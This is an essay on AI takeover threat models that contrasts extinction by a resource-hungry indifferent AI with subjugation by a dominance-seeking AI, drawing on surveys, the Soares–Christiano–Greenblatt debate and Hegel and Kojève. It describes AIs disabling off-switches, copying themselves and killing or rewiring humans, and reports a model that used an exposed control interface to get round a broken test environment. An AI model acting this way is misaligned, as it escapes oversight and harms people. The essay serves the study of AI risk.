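# Extinction by an indifferent AI and subjugation by a dominance-seeking AI

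## Two motives for an AI takeover and the fates that could follow

In an AI takeover, AI systems that no human controls gain effectively all power, against the intentions of those who built them. None has occurred, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will and what would happen to humanity afterwards. The most common prediction among those who fear a takeover is that an AI with a goal unrelated to people would drive humanity extinct because people were in the way. A less common prediction is subjugation, in which humans survive under the AI's rule as its inferiors and cannot end it. The outcome would depend largely on why the AI wanted power.

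Suppose two AIs have each taken full control of a world of eight billion people. One, the chip-maker, wants as many computer chips as possible, and it took over because humans held the mines, factories and power stations. People still occupy land, use electricity and might some day try to switch it off, and their deaths wouldn't set back its goal, so on this reasoning it would kill them all. The other AI, the ruler, wants to stand above everyone. Killing people would leave it with nobody to stand above, so by the same reasoning it would keep them alive.

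Both halves of that reasoning can fail. Seeing where takes some definitions.

### Wanting power and wanting rank

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach another goal. For the chip-maker, chips are terminal and control of the world is instrumental, so it would have had no reason to conquer the world if someone had offered it the same number of chips without the conquest. This makes it an indifferent AI, one whose goals give no weight to humans and which seeks power only as a means. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a policy paper, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, in a footnote. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, and "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". Another footnote quotes the philosopher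 Nick Bostrom, who adds in his book *Superintelligence* that humans also depend for their survival on many more local resources, which an AI might want too.

An AI can be indifferent to people and still have a reason to overpower them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a capable goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, guard its goals against change and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. For example, a machine built to play chess would have reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can't play while it is off. It would also have reason to acquire more hardware, which would help it play better. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general thesis instrumental convergence. It holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve its final goal across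 a wide range of final goals and situations, so a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. The thesis concerns what would be useful to an agent, and it doesn't settle whether the systems that companies train will act accordingly. If the thesis is right, though, a seizure of power is poor evidence that an AI wants to dominate. An AI whose goal is to make chips and one whose goal is to rule would both have reason to gather money, copy themselves to new machines and disable the off-switch, and an observer might be unable to tell them apart until they had won.

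The ruler differs from the indifferent AI in having a rank motive, a terminal goal of standing above other agents. In *The Evolution of Prestige*, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguished two routes to rank among people: dominance, which is rank taken by force or fear, and prestige, which is rank that others freely give out of admiration. They explained prestige by the benefits of learning. People defer to a skilled hunter because deference gets them time near him, where they can copy what he does. Lower-ranking people therefore seek out a prestigious individual and watch him closely, whereas they keep their distance from a dominant one and avoid staring at him. An AI with a rank motive could want either kind of rank. It could make people fear it even if they loathed it, but admiration means something only from people who can withhold it, so an AI that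 wanted prestige would presumably have to leave humans more freedom of mind.

A rank motive is easiest to picture in brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns as the human brain does. Its programmers would write its reward function, the rule that scores what the system does and so shapes what it comes to want. People seem to have some built-in concern with status, and programmers who borrowed from the human design might copy it. It is an open question whether they would, and whether other ways of building AI could produce a rank motive by accident.

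The desire for rank is also easy to confuse with cruelty, but a ruler may want obedience without wanting pain. A king who cares only that his subjects bow, pay taxes and never challenge him would not object if a physician offered them all a cure for toothache, because it would not make them less obedient. Sadism is a terminal preference that others suffer, so a sadistic king would ban the cure even if every subject had already submitted. Spite is a terminal preference for frustrating what others want. A spiteful AI that learned that humans longed to visit Mars might block every launch, even if the launches used none of its resources and posed no threat to its position, and it would do so whether or not the disappointment hurt much.

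In practice, sadism and the desire for dominance can lead to the same acts, because a ruler that doesn't enjoy inflicting pain can still torture rebels to stay in power. But the distinction affects how bad subjugation would be. Some writers worry above all about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A sadistic AI in control of the future would pose such a risk almost by definition. An AI that wanted only to dominate might also pose one, but it would take a further argument to show that its subjects would be miserable.

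### Four combinations of motive and fate

Set the two motives against the two fates and there are four cases to consider.

| Motive | Humans die | Humans live |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The AI takes the land, energy and matter that humans need, or kills them because they might interfere. | Killing everyone would cost the AI more than it gained, or living humans are of some use to it. They survive without power. |
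| Rank | The AI kills humans because they might overthrow it, or because it has other agents to stand above. | The AI wants humans beneath it and keeps them there. This is subjugation. |

The usual pairing of indifference with death and a rank motive with survival covers only the top left and the bottom right. The top right is disempowered survival, in which humans live on without control of the future, under an AI that does not aim to keep them beneath it. To those humans, this might look a lot like subjugation, since they cannot vote the AI out in either case. One difference would appear if humans found a way to become the AI's equals without getting in its way. An AI with a rank motive would have to stop them, because their equality would itself defeat its goal, while an indifferent AI would not object.

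The bottom-left combination is possible because a rank motive is a goal of standing above other agents, who need not be human. An AI could in principle rule over lesser AIs and do without people. An AI that wanted as many subordinates as possible would have a reason to keep people alive or breed more of them, but one that wanted only to have nobody above it could achieve that on an empty planet.

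To claim that a rank motive favours human survival is therefore to compare two conditional probabilities:

P(humans live | takeover by an AI with a rank motive) > P(humans live | takeover by an indifferent AI)

Stories about why a ruler needs subjects are relevant only to the left-hand side of the inequality. If indifferent AIs would usually spare people anyway, a rank motive could improve little on that, but if they would nearly always kill, even an unreliable interest in having subjects could make a large difference. How often subjugation would follow a takeover also depends on how common the motive is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one takeover in a hundred came from an AI with a rank motive and that nine in ten of those left humanity alive as subjects. Subjugation by such an AI would then follow 0.9% of takeovers, however firmly the inequality held.

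### How surveys and policy papers join the two fates

Expert surveys do little to help choose between the columns of the table, because the best-known series combines both fates in one question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at top AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 round, which asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, all of which combined the two fates. One asked about future AI advances in general, another specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and the third set a limit of 100 years.

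Grace and colleagues had a sensible reason to group permanent disempowerment with extinction. Another question in the survey had asked about the overall impact of advanced AI, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst option, and they wanted to know how much of the probability on that option was for outcomes as grave as extinction and how much was for lesser harms. The problem is that abbreviated descriptions leave out disempowerment. Their heading for the results is "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and a table caption also mentions only extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods is closer to the original with "extinction or similar", though that phrase doesn't name disempowerment either.

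In 2023, the median answer to the plainest version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round, which dates from 2024 and whose results appeared in September 2026. The median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. Portfolio warns that the question covered more than extinction.

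A researcher who answers 10% may be certain that a takeover would kill everyone, or certain that it would leave everyone alive and powerless. The word "similarly" also invites respondents to count only the kinds of disempowerment they judge about as severe as extinction. Someone who expects life under an AI to be tolerable should therefore leave that outcome out, and someone who expects it to be far worse than death has no way to express this. Because "disempowerment" covers both disempowered survival and subjugation, even a separate figure for it would not show whether respondents expected the AI to be indifferent or to seek dominance.

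At least one survey has asked about extinction by itself. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites work by Karger and colleagues, who in 2022 asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave 0.38%. Subtracting the 3% from AI Impacts' 5% would not give the chance that humans survive without power, because the two surveys had different respondents and different deadlines. The 95% confidence interval on the AI experts' figure also runs from 0.49% to 10%, which includes 5%. The same article reports that apparently unimportant changes of wording can shift answers a good deal.

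Later researchers have kept the joined phrase. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that adapted the question for an audience at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the question. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, one of which was loss of control over AI. This sorts the answers by cause, but each category still combines outcomes in which people die with outcomes in which they survive.

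The informal term "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, has the same ambiguity. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means something narrower, "literally everyone on the planet dying".

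Policy papers also blur the difference between an AI that ignores people and an AI that rules them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026), the conference version of the policy paper that quotes Yudkowsky, sorts expert opinion on AI into camps. Adherents of what it calls the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. The introduction first gives the expected result as extinction or "permanent disempowerment", then one paragraph later as extinction or "permanent subjugation of all of humanity", without noting the change.

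Amadori and colleagues concede that humanity survives in some of the scenarios under this heading. They keep the name because extinction is the most common prediction in the camp, and because they regard all the outcomes as "of similar magnitude and irrevocability to extinction". Grouping the outcomes this way may be precise enough for a government deciding whether to let anyone build such a system, but it assumes that subjugation is about as bad as death, which is one of the points in dispute.

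The reason they report for expecting the end of human life is that most goals a superintelligence might have would require abundant energy and computing infrastructure. At some point it would therefore divert resources from human use, perhaps by covering the planet's surface with data centres. This is the chip-maker's reasoning, and it doesn't explain permanent subjugation, since an AI that wants the land for data centres has no evident use for subjects.

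## Whether an indifferent AI would kill everyone or let humans live

The worse humanity's chances are under an indifferent AI, the more a rank motive could improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares think these chances are close to zero. Bostrom was more cautious in *Superintelligence*, writing that the outcome could easily be a quick extinction. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would still have more than one sufficient reason to kill them. He was answering people who expect an AI to leave humans alone because it has no particular reason to hurt them.

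### How people would die

The most direct reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone is to secure control. Until it has done so, opponents could cut its power, attack its data centres or build a second AI to fight it. Soares stresses the second AI because that danger would remain after the first AI had won. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious opponent even if the people were not. The AI could try to prevent this by watching everybody closely, but Soares thinks it would find killing them much easier than running a surveillance system that clever people were always trying to evade.

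This reason weakens as the AI gets stronger. In a long reply to Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a weak AI might kill a great many people during a takeover, to carry out threats or because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't cause trouble. But he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that guarding each living person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

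What an AI would gain or risk by killing everyone also depends on timing. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AIs exterminate humanity only after they have a robot economy of their own. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has observed that by then the killing makes almost no difference to their hold on power, and that doing it any earlier would have risked a stronger human response.

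People could also die as a by-product of the AI's industry. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so if the AI kept doubling the number of its factories and data centres, they would eventually make the planet too hot for people and crops to survive. The buildings might take over the farmland before that, and in the extreme case their heat would boil the oceans. Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than the grander projects for harvesting the Sun that Soares describes. The danger would be greatest if several powerful AIs were at war. Growing a few days faster gains almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share at its rivals' expense, so any AI that slowed down for the sake of people would risk losing out to the others. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after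 a takeover.

An indifferent AI might also use the matter and energy that people live on or consist of. Soares suggests that it could burn the biosphere for energy to speed up its early projects. The Sun contains far more matter and energy. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay from January 2025, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. The essay also cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who showed that the maximum speed of a computer is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted to compute as much as physics allows would therefore have reason to use the Sun as raw material. It might begin by enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures all its light, and the Earth would then freeze.

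An obvious reply is that space is big and the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares answers that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose. It would take the asteroids and the Earth too, so long as the Earth yielded more than it cost to exploit. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky works out what the AI would lose by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth. The Earth has a radius *r* of 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that falls on it is

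πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could spare the money without noticing, but that gives him no reason to hand it over.

The argument assumes that the AI always has a use for more light. Yudkowsky defends this partly with an incident from OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, a model from 2024. The model's task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but the software had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems rewards persistence, so companies that want an AI to cure cancer won't settle for an easygoing one. The incident does show a model going to unexpected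 lengths to finish a task that people had set it. It doesn't show that a model would want all the sunlight, since a very persistent system could have a goal that a modest amount of energy would satisfy. But such limited goals would protect people only if every AI had them. Greenblatt argues that one AI bent on rapid growth would be enough to cause extinction unless the others stopped it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humans to horses. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on their book's website, they write that the horse population fell by upwards of 80% from its peak around 1910, as cars took over the work. The remaining horses are either still useful or belong to people who like them. Humans could survive an AI takeover for the same reasons, but Yudkowsky and Soares rule out usefulness, because a superintelligence could rearrange the matter in a human body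 into something that served it better. They also don't expect an AI to feel affection for humans. The comparison supports a catastrophic collapse more firmly than extinction, since some people's fondness for horses was enough to keep them in existence.

### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt set out the case for survival in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in September 2025. He accepts the core of the case for extinction, that everyone would die if AIs held all the power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. He disagrees about how often a takeover would meet those conditions. He thinks sparing people would take so few resources that a very slight reason to do it could be enough.

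Keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its expansion into space. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are constantly passing out of reach, and an AI that sends out its probes a month late loses some of them forever. The AI could build up its industry at full speed until it was able to make shelters, then pause if necessary while it moved people in. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano had earlier estimated the loss at between a trillionth and a billionth, and he also thought a month's delay more likely than a year's. Greenblatt thinks that even giving the survivors an entire star would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay.

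An AI with only a slight motive to spare people might keep them alive but destroy everything around them, for example by boiling the oceans while humans sat in shelters. Preserving the Earth would take longer, probably less than a year and at most about three, though Greenblatt still expects this to use less than a billionth of the AI's total resources. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on a computer, would use the least. He guesses that it might use about a trillionth.

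Yudkowsky's half a billionth measures the sunlight an AI would lose by sparing humans, and Greenblatt's figure measures the time it would lose, but the two are close enough that the size of the loss is not their main disagreement. Yudkowsky argues that even a tiny loss gives an AI no reason to spare humans if it doesn't want them to survive. Greenblatt thinks most AIs would want human survival a little, or would make a deal with someone who did.

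Christiano is a major source of the hope that an AI would care about humans. He calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and observes that people would willingly spend far more than that on minor causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy. A mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it, although some of those preferences could be hostile. Language models also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their makers reward them for acting kindly. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of evolutionary accidents that training won't repeat. Christiano is unpersuaded, because a long list of separate causes of kindness suggests that kindness is easy to produce.

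An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it expected something in return. It might expect to meet an alien civilisation that would trade something for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. If humans somewhere beyond the AI's reach had kept control of their own AIs, they could decide to devote some of their resources to the goals of any AI that spares its humans. An AI that predicted this would have a reason to spare its own. In a version Christiano describes, the successful humans could create simulated AIs that wrongly believe they have conquered the world, and reward the ones that treat their captives well. An AI that couldn't rule out being one of these simulated AIs would have an incentive to treat its captives well.

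All of this requires the AI to accept the reasoning, and Greenblatt concedes that it might not. Soares doubts most of the reasoning. He considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks most people would call that death.

The difference between kindness and trade matters because an AI that cares about people even slightly is not strictly indifferent. When a reader asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism came from each, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from kindness. A strictly indifferent AI would have reason to spare people only for trade or for whatever use it has for living humans.

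### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's numbers all assume that a takeover has already happened. He begins with industrial expansion, in which he includes both accidental destruction and the deliberate use of the Earth's matter and energy. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed expensive, it might be racing other AIs, or it might simply never get round to such a minor priority. Multiplying the chances gives

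0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. Two considerations raise this a little. He sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. And some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, and this includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

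If expansion hasn't already caused extinction, he estimates that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. This includes deaths from the fighting and from any killing that helps the AI hold on to power. He expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, because they would have more trouble winning without mass killing, or if there are many rogue AIs, because failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. But limiting casualties might help an AI keep its human allies. He also notes that human coups tend to kill a small fraction of the population.

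Greenblatt's remaining category is AIs that actively want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing. Training could produce such a preference because humans are so prominent in it, but he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably end up with goals less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
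| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die, extinction included; about 30% of people dead on average |
| The takeover and securing power afterwards | 5%, if expansion has not caused extinction | About 25% of people dead on average, on the same condition |
| An AI that wants people dead or transformed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people dead on average |

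The extinction figures add up to roughly 24%, and he gives the total as about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, which adds another quarter and brings the expected toll to about half of humanity. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean half of humanity would die in a typical takeover.

These figures are Greenblatt's guesses. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observes that nobody has a scientific method for setting such odds. The result depends heavily on the 85% at the start. One commenter on the notes liked the structure of the argument but could not put the chance of even slight care, with trade included, above 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the result from about 70% to 12%.

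Greenblatt's 25% covers any AI that goes badly against its developer's intentions, including some that care about people and some that want them dead. The odds of survival would probably be worse with indifferent AIs alone, because he attributes a large part of the motivation to spare people to kindness, and only a small part of the deaths to hostility.

John Clark Levin, in a response to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. He doubts that people would do nothing while the oceans heated up. He expects them to fight, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that hospitals, armies and supply chains hold down the death toll until they fail, after which it can rise very quickly. His figures imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. But his category for the worst outcomes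 combines extinction with the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, so we can't use his figures to work out how likely it is that anyone would survive.

Greenblatt doesn't think the gap between his view and the gloomier ones should change what people do about AI. He thinks a takeover would be a disaster worth great effort to prevent whether it killed 25% of people or 90%, and he expects the survivors to lose control of the future in either case. But when comparing extinction with subjugation, most of the disagreement is about how many people an indifferent AI would kill.

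### What counts as death

Greenblatt counts a person as dead, even if their body is still alive, if an AI alters them without their informed consent in a way that they would consider about as bad as death, or that turns them into an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them highly approve of it. Uploading someone also counts as killing them, unless they consented or would be content with it on reflection. He defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It doesn't count as extinction if humans freely choose to die out or to turn themselves into something else.

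If an AI took over and rewired all eight billion people to adore it, Greenblatt would count this as extinction, even though nobody had physically died. If the AI did it out of a desire for admiration, many people would call it extreme subjugation. His 25% therefore includes some outcomes in which human bodies stay alive, although he thinks such outcomes are unlikely.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AIs kill humanity with biological weapons but keep some human-like creatures they have engineered, which differ from people about as much as a corgi differs from a wolf. The creatures spend their days in something like an office, looking at reports of what the AIs are doing and approving of everything, because their approval satisfies some of the AIs' drives. Since the original humans are dead, this is extinction by Greenblatt's definition and by most others. But if the AIs had made the creatures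 by altering living people, humanity would count as having survived if we went only by the number of deaths.

The definition counts a person as surviving even if they spend the rest of their life in a shelter on a ruined planet, but not if their mind has been altered so that it is no longer their own. Greenblatt notes that living people might suffer fates as bad as death or worse, but he does not estimate how often this would happen.

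### Whether slight care would be enough

Soares thinks that an AI with a weak preference about humans would probably satisfy it in a distorted way. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, that an AI's preferences would interact. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans might also want to change them. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that one person could destroy humanity by wishing for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulation, where the first people to master the system could make themselves permanent dictators.

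Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and they don't expect an AI to get even this far. If it did, many of the results would count as survival in the ordinary sense. The examples are better evidence that slight care would give people bad lives than that it would leave no one alive. In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares had already said that the discussion made him somewhat more willing to believe that an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them instead of killing them, although he had not settled on a probability.

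Christiano doubts that it is so hard to care about someone without ruining them. If humans tried to help a weaker species and that species clearly hated the help, most people would try something else. An AI could do the same without a perfect theory of human wellbeing. It could ask people whether they wanted to be uploaded and accept the answer. Greenblatt likewise thinks that caring about people naturally includes not uploading those who would see it as death, and that this would require little more of the AI. Soares replies that people's preferences are too inconsistent to guide an AI so reliably. People might agree to each of a series of changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start.

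Another objection to Greenblatt accepts that the AI cares a little about people as they are, and denies that this would make it pay. Sparing the Earth might cost a billionth of everything the AI could reach, but a billionth of everything could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Suppose that the AI can settle *N* galaxies, that each is worth *v* to it, and that the survival of humanity is worth *h*. If sparing people costs it *c* galaxies, it will do so only when

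h > c × v

The total *N* doesn't appear in this condition, so it makes no difference that the AI has vast resources. If letting humans live means giving up one galaxy, the AI has to value human survival more than whatever else it could do with that galaxy, and a slight preference for it wouldn't be enough.

Greenblatt's answer is that he means something different by slight care. He has in mind an AI that divides its resources among its goals and gives some small share *w* to people. Such an AI spares them when

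w ≥ c / N

so with a billion galaxies in reach and one at stake, a share of one billionth is enough. He thinks this is a natural way to care, because people often do it. Even those who try to maximise the good of the whole universe would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for one more galaxy, or to wipe out an alien species for the sake of its planet. The critic's response was that this describes some common human behaviour, and would suit a mind made up of sub-agents that bargain like members of a parliament, but is a poor fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, the method in which a system learns from rewards. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would give people nothing.

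The disagreement is therefore about whether training would produce an AI that behaves according to the first condition or the second. Human behaviour shows that an intelligent agent can behave according to the second, but not how common this would be among AIs. No existing AI has had to choose whether to give up resources on the scale of a galaxy.

### When the AI still needs workers

An indifferent AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive if it took over before it had enough robots to replace them. People mine the copper, run the power stations and replace broken parts in data centres. If the AI killed everyone right away, it would soon lose its electricity. It would do better to keep people working and prevent them from striking, sabotaging the machines or building a rival AI. If it succeeded, the result would be subjugation, even though the AI had no interest in dominating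 people.

The AI would want to shorten the period in which it depended on human workers, because they are slow, need food and may rebel, so it would put many of them to work on the robots that would replace them. A dominance-seeking AI might use the same labour camps and police for a while, but it would still want human subjects once the robots were ready. The indifferent AI would no longer have a reason to keep them. How long the period lasted would depend on how advanced robotics was at the time of the takeover and how fast the AI could improve it.

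Some people hope that humans could still earn a living after machines surpassed them at everything. They appeal to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky explains with two imaginary countries that eat hot dogs in buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. If each country makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. But if Freedonia makes extra buns and trades thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain even though Freedonia is better at making everything.

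The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on existing and that Freedonia can't take their land. Yudkowsky objects that an AI wouldn't be restricted in this way. If machines could produce more than people from the same land and sunlight, the AI would gain more by replacing people than by trading with them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after the car arrived, but that work didn't always cover the cost of feeding them.

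Workers who expected robots to replace them might demand, while the AI still needed them, that it promise to support them afterwards. But they would have no way to enforce the promise once the robots were running. The AI might keep it if it had a slight preference for human survival, or if someone offered it something in exchange for keeping humans alive. Otherwise, it might stop supporting workers it no longer needed.

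## Why an AI that wants rank might keep humans alive, and when it would not

An AI that wants rank might want people around even after robots have taken over their work, because it would need someone to outrank. This argument has seven steps.

1. The AI wants, for its own sake, to stand above other agents.
2. Standing above is a relation. A mountain can be heavy on its own, but an agent can stand above others only if there are others.
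3. The dead are no longer agents, so nobody stands above them.
4. If the AI killed every other agent, it would stand above nobody and fail to get what it wants.
5. The AI therefore has a reason to keep some other agents alive.
6. Humans are the other agents available.
7. The AI therefore has a reason to keep humans alive.

The first five steps show at most that the AI would not want to be alone. Step 6 is the first to involve humans, and it is the weakest because a superintelligence could build other agents if it wanted them.

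Step 3 also fails if the AI only wants to have conquered humanity. It would achieve that goal on the day it won, and nothing that happened to humans afterwards could undo it, just as a chess champion has still beaten her opponents after they die. The argument works only for an AI that wants to keep outranking others.

Even then, fear of a rebellion might give the AI a stronger reason to kill humans than to spare them. But if Greenblatt is right that sparing everyone would use less than a billionth of an AI's resources, a fairly weak reason to spare them could be enough, as long as it was a reason to keep humans in particular.

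### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the classic account of why a victor needs the loser alive in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). He starts from the claim that a being is self-conscious only when another self-conscious being recognises it. Suppose two such beings meet for the first time. Each is sure of its own importance but has no outside confirmation of it, so each tries to get that from the other. They fight to the death because each must risk its life to prove that it cares about something more than staying alive.

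If one fighter dies, the survivor has shown that he was prepared to die, but a corpse can't recognise him. Hegel writes that the two let each other go indifferently, "like things". The fight can produce recognition only if one of them gives in. The winner then becomes the lord and the loser becomes his bondsman, who recognises him and works for him.

But the lord doesn't get the recognition he wanted from an independent mind, because by winning he has made the other mind dependent. Genuine recognition would also have to be mutual, and the lord gives none back, so Hegel calls the result "one-sided and unequal". Hegel thinks the bondsman eventually does better, because the fear of death unsettles everything he took for granted, and by shaping things through his work he discovers that he has a mind of his own.

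In lectures given in Paris in the 1930s and collected in *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1969), Alexandre Kojève turned this into a theory of what makes people human. He argued that people, unlike animals, want others to desire and value them, which is why they will fight over a medal or an enemy's flag that has no biological use. On this reading, the victor gains nothing by killing his opponent and should take away only his independence, leaving him his life and consciousness. Kojève adds that a person wants recognition from many others and, in the extreme case, from everyone. An AI with a similar desire would have a reason to keep all eight billion people alive.

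An AI that wants rank would also have the problem that Kojève attributes to the master. The master wants recognition from someone he considers worthy of giving it, but he considers the slave an animal or a thing, so he is in an "existential impasse". Patrick Riley, in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, quotes Kojève as writing that winning a slave's recognition "is not to get oneself recognized by a man". The fight for mastery makes this worse because it kills the opponents who would rather die than submit, and their recognition would have been worth the most.

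An AI that found its human subjects unsatisfying could free them and seek recognition from equals, but it would then lose its rank. It could keep ruling them and stay disappointed, which is roughly what Kojève expects of the master, who in his view can only remain a master or die. Or it could get rid of them and find better subordinates. The story of the lord and bondsman therefore gives an AI a stronger reason to spare humans when it defeats them than to keep them alive forever.

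The AI's position would also differ from the lord's. The lord lives off the bondsman's work, so he would have a practical reason to keep him even if the recognition was worthless. An AI with robots to do its work would not have that reason. It might also have risked very little to gain its position. Kojève's master earns his standing by risking his life for prestige, but an AI could keep backup copies and wait until it was sure to win.

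Hegel probably did not mean to describe what rulers want. *Self-Consciousness*, a commentary on this part of his book, accepts that he could have started his story from primitive desire but points out that he didn't. He had just been discussing Kantian theories of understanding, and the commentary explains the move from these to the master and slave through the philosopher J. G. Fichte, whom it treats as the parable's most immediate source. If this is right, Hegel was continuing an argument about how a mind can be certain of itself, and the ruler who wants prestige is largely Kojève's creation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève (1902—1968)* likewise describes his interpretation as an original one that reads Hegel through Marx and Heidegger. Arthur (1983) observes that Kojève put the master and servant at the centre of the whole book, in a quasi-Marxist way.

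Hegel's story of the master and slave also fits actual slavery imperfectly. In *Hegel's Master and Slave*, Badiou (2017) considers the story with real slavery in mind and asks what it cannot explain. The slave market is one obvious candidate, because a planter who bought people for their labour and sold them when the price was right did not depend on any of them for his sense of who he was.

Hegel's claim is also hard to apply to AI because he makes it about self-conscious beings in general. If he is right, a self-conscious chip-making AI would need recognition as much as an AI that wants to rule, and the contrast between their motives would disappear. If the claim is true only of humans, or of beings with human-like desires, we can't apply it to an AI until someone shows that the AI has those desires.

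### How many subordinates would be enough

How many people a ruler would want to keep alive depends on what it counts as standing above others. Suppose an AI has complete control of a world with eight billion people and no other agents, and is deciding whether to keep all of them alive, a thousand or none. This example and its numbers are invented. Let N be the number of living agents below the AI.

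| What the AI wants | Score if it keeps 8 billion people | Score if it keeps 1,000 | Score if it keeps nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many subordinates as possible: N | 8,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nobody above it: 1 if true, 0 if false | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A high share of all agents below it: N/(N + 1) | 0.9999999999 | 0.999 | 0 |

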